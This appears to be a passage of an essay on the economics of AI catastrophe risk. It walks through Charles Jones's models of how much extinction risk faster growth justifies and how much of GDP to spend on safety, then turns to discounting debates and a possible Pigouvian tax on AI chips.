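The AI model mostly organises judgement, but that can still help people who disagree. Its builders cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after a model led them to discuss particular assumptions. The Carlsmith model could likewise show two people that they disagree only about step three, though it can't show which of them is right.

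### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposed that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how large a risk people should accept. He left the causes of the catastrophe out of his calculations.

The answer depends on η, the elasticity of marginal utility, because a high η means that the extra wealth soon adds little to people's welfare. A simplified calculation, not Jones's own, shows the effect. Take someone with 40 years to live who cares only about their own life and doesn't discount the future. Without AI, their consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Set the value of a year of life at 4.5 times today's yearly consumption, so that 40 years are worth 180 times as much. The largest risk worth taking is

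1 − (lifetime welfare without AI) / (lifetime welfare with AI, if people survive)

| η | Largest acceptable risk | If AI also doubles remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 71% |
| 2 | 8% | 55% |
| 3 | 4% | 52% |

Enough growth could justify almost any risk if η is 1, but if η is 2, even infinite wealth starting tomorrow would justify a risk of only 12.5 percent. In the climate debate, Pindyck considered values of η from about 1 to 3 reasonable, so the whole middle column is open to dispute.

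The last column shows why longer life changes the answer so much. The thousandth dollar a day adds less to welfare than the first, but an extra healthy year is worth nearly as much as the one before it. The earlier paper found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, a finding that *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) describes as surprising.

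These percentages are far too high for anyone who cares about what happens after their own death, because the calculation counts extinction only as the deaths of people now alive and gives no weight to the end of humanity. A parent who would take a 55 percent risk for a longer life might not take it on behalf of their children.

It also assumes that avoiding AI means avoiding the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology in general may lower the total risk, because civilisation then spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage lasts 40 years and carries a 0.5 percent risk each year, the total risk is about 18 percent. Passing through it twice as fast lowers that to about 10 percent. A richer society is also willing to give up more for safety. But their result applies to growth that speeds up every kind of technology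 equally, and they allow that it can fail if policy is bad enough or if speed is itself dangerous. It is not safe to assume either equal progress or the absence of those problems if AI abilities advance faster than the means of controlling them.

### How much should we spend on safety?

Jones's 2025 paper takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. It begins with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which US agencies put at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth

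1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person. That exceeds a year's US output per head, which is about $85,000. The comparison is less absurd than it looks, because the $100,000 buys safety for the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people could pay in instalments of 5 to 10 percent of their income a year.

Jones finds some support in the response to Covid. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. This shows that rich countries will pay heavily to avoid a risk of this size, though Jones says it doesn't show that 4 percent was the right amount.

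The $100,000 is what complete safety would be worth, and nobody is selling complete safety. To decide how much to spend, Jones needs to know how far spending lowers the risk. At the best level of spending,

(share of income spent) / (share consumed) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. With a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

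For the full model, he needs an equation for the risk that remains. If people spend z years' worth of GDP in total, it is

q = q₀ × [1 − φ × (1 − (1 − ξ)^z)]

Here q₀ is the risk if people spend nothing (Jones writes δ for q), φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, q₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, η is 2, and the danger arrives in ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, or about $13,000 per person, every year until the danger arrives. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

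The table shows how the 15.8 percent changes when Jones varies one input at a time.

| Input | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial risk: 0.5% or 2% | 8.3% | 23.2% |
| VSL: $5 million or $15 million | 8.3% | 20.2% |
| Removable share (φ): 20% or 80% | 5.9% | 20.8% |
| Effect of one year's GDP (ξ): 20% or 80% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Years until the danger: 5 or 20 | 16.9% | 10.2% |

Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10 million draws. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the draws. It was zero in a third, mostly because the risk was small or the spending did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk range up to 10 percent instead of 2, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

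These answers are all finite, unlike the price in Weitzman's dismal theorem, because the worst outcome in Jones's model is death, and the VSL gives death a finite cost. People can dispute the $10 million figure, but it comes from evidence on what people pay to avoid risks. The risks in those studies are much smaller than 1 percent.

For the initial risk, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. His baseline of 1 percent is lower than either median. Multiplying experts' probabilities by a stated loss is close to what Pindyck proposed as an alternative to climate models.

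Estimates of how much spending reduces the risk have no such support. Jones's short calculation uses an effectiveness of 0.01, but the corresponding figure in the full model's baseline is 0.275, more than 27 times as high. His equation also has a sharp threshold below which people should spend nothing. At the baseline values, if spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, people should spend 7.2 percent of GDP a year. The threshold is about 15 percent, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish that from 20 percent.

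Even the result of zero depends on the shape of the curve. In Jones's equation, the first billion dollars buys only slightly more safety than the next, but it seems just as reasonable to expect researchers to try the cheapest and most promising ideas first. The next table compares his curve with one that has √z in place of z. Both give the same effect for spending one year's GDP, but the second rises faster at the start.

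| Removable risk that one year's GDP removes | Best spending, Jones's curve | Best spending, √z curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.9% |

The second curve supports less spending when research works well, and more when it works badly. Jones's choice of equation therefore matters about as much as the choice of damage function in DICE. The random draws don't test that choice, since all 10 million use the same curve. Still, almost 1 percent of GDP is a lot of money, so the case for spending something doesn't depend on his curve.

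### Would economists quarrel about discounting again?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, has warned that economists may bring the faults of climate economics to AI. Forbes' *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, which the institute promotes, criticises work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on regulating transformative technologies. Jones summarises their finding as a case for delaying such technologies when the harm would be irreversible. The article objects to their use of the Ramsey framework, which it considers scientifically shaky and which also underlies the social cost of carbon. It also warns that such models could give academic authority to a policy agenda that activists had already chosen.

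The framework does depend on contestable values, as the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern showed. But the discount rate matters much less in Jones's calculation than in DICE, because the danger it considers is only a decade away. Raising his annual discount rate on welfare from 1 to 5 percent, while keeping the value of a statistical life the same, lowers optimal spending from 15.8 to about 11 percent of GDP.

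The dispute about later generations returns if Jones counts them. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP. With a thousand such generations, the same equation gives about 83 percent, which no electorate would accept. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make this objection to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should largely determine what we do now. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on a principle that demands extreme sacrifices from living people, and that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more prevention without that principle.

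Jones's baseline avoids the Stern dispute by counting only people already alive. That is also an ethical choice, and most people would probably give their unborn grandchildren some weight. But it makes the case for spending harder to dismiss, because someone who rejects Stern's ethics entirely can still accept the argument.

### A social cost without a ton

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. AI companies impose risks on everyone else, so the argument for a tax is the same as Pigou's. To set the rate as climate economists do, a government would need a "social cost of AI", meaning the harm from one more unit of something.

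Carbon dioxide suits this method unusually well. A ton does the same harm to the climate whatever its source, and warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions. Effective compute, the measure GATE uses, is the nearest equivalent for AI, but people can use the same amount to predict how proteins fold or to design a virus. The danger also depends on how carefully a company tests its systems and who can steal them.

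Pigou's tax should equal the harm from one more chip, which can differ greatly from the average harm per chip. In a rough calculation, a 1 percent risk to 340 million Americans, at $10 million per life, is an expected loss of $34 trillion, or an average of $1.7 million for each of 20 million chips. But if the danger comes mainly from the most capable system, an extra chip in a bank's data centre adds almost nothing to it, while the chips that make a dangerous training run possible might account for nearly all of it. An extra chip used for safety research might even reduce the risk, in which case it should be subsidised.

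Some of AI's harm comes from carbon emissions, which are measured in tons, so Ye, Tol and Wang could express it as a higher social cost of carbon (SCC). That estimate covers only AI's effect on the climate, which is not what Cowen was asking about.

Governments can also start from a target instead of a price, as Britain does for carbon. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose caps on resource use and "satisficing", or aiming for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. Other writers look to the politics and law of climate change more than to its models. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, draw lessons for AI from climate policy, and Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* adds lessons from the energy industry,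 which shale gas, solar power and batteries changed within 20 years.

Economists might still find a common unit if they measured the danger instead of the computing. A one-in-a-million chance of killing every American amounts to 340 expected deaths, or $3.4 billion at the usual value of a statistical life. A regulator could charge a company that much for each millionth of risk that a new system added. But someone would have to measure the added risk, and the estimates of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report differ by more than 10 percentage points, or 100,000 millionths.
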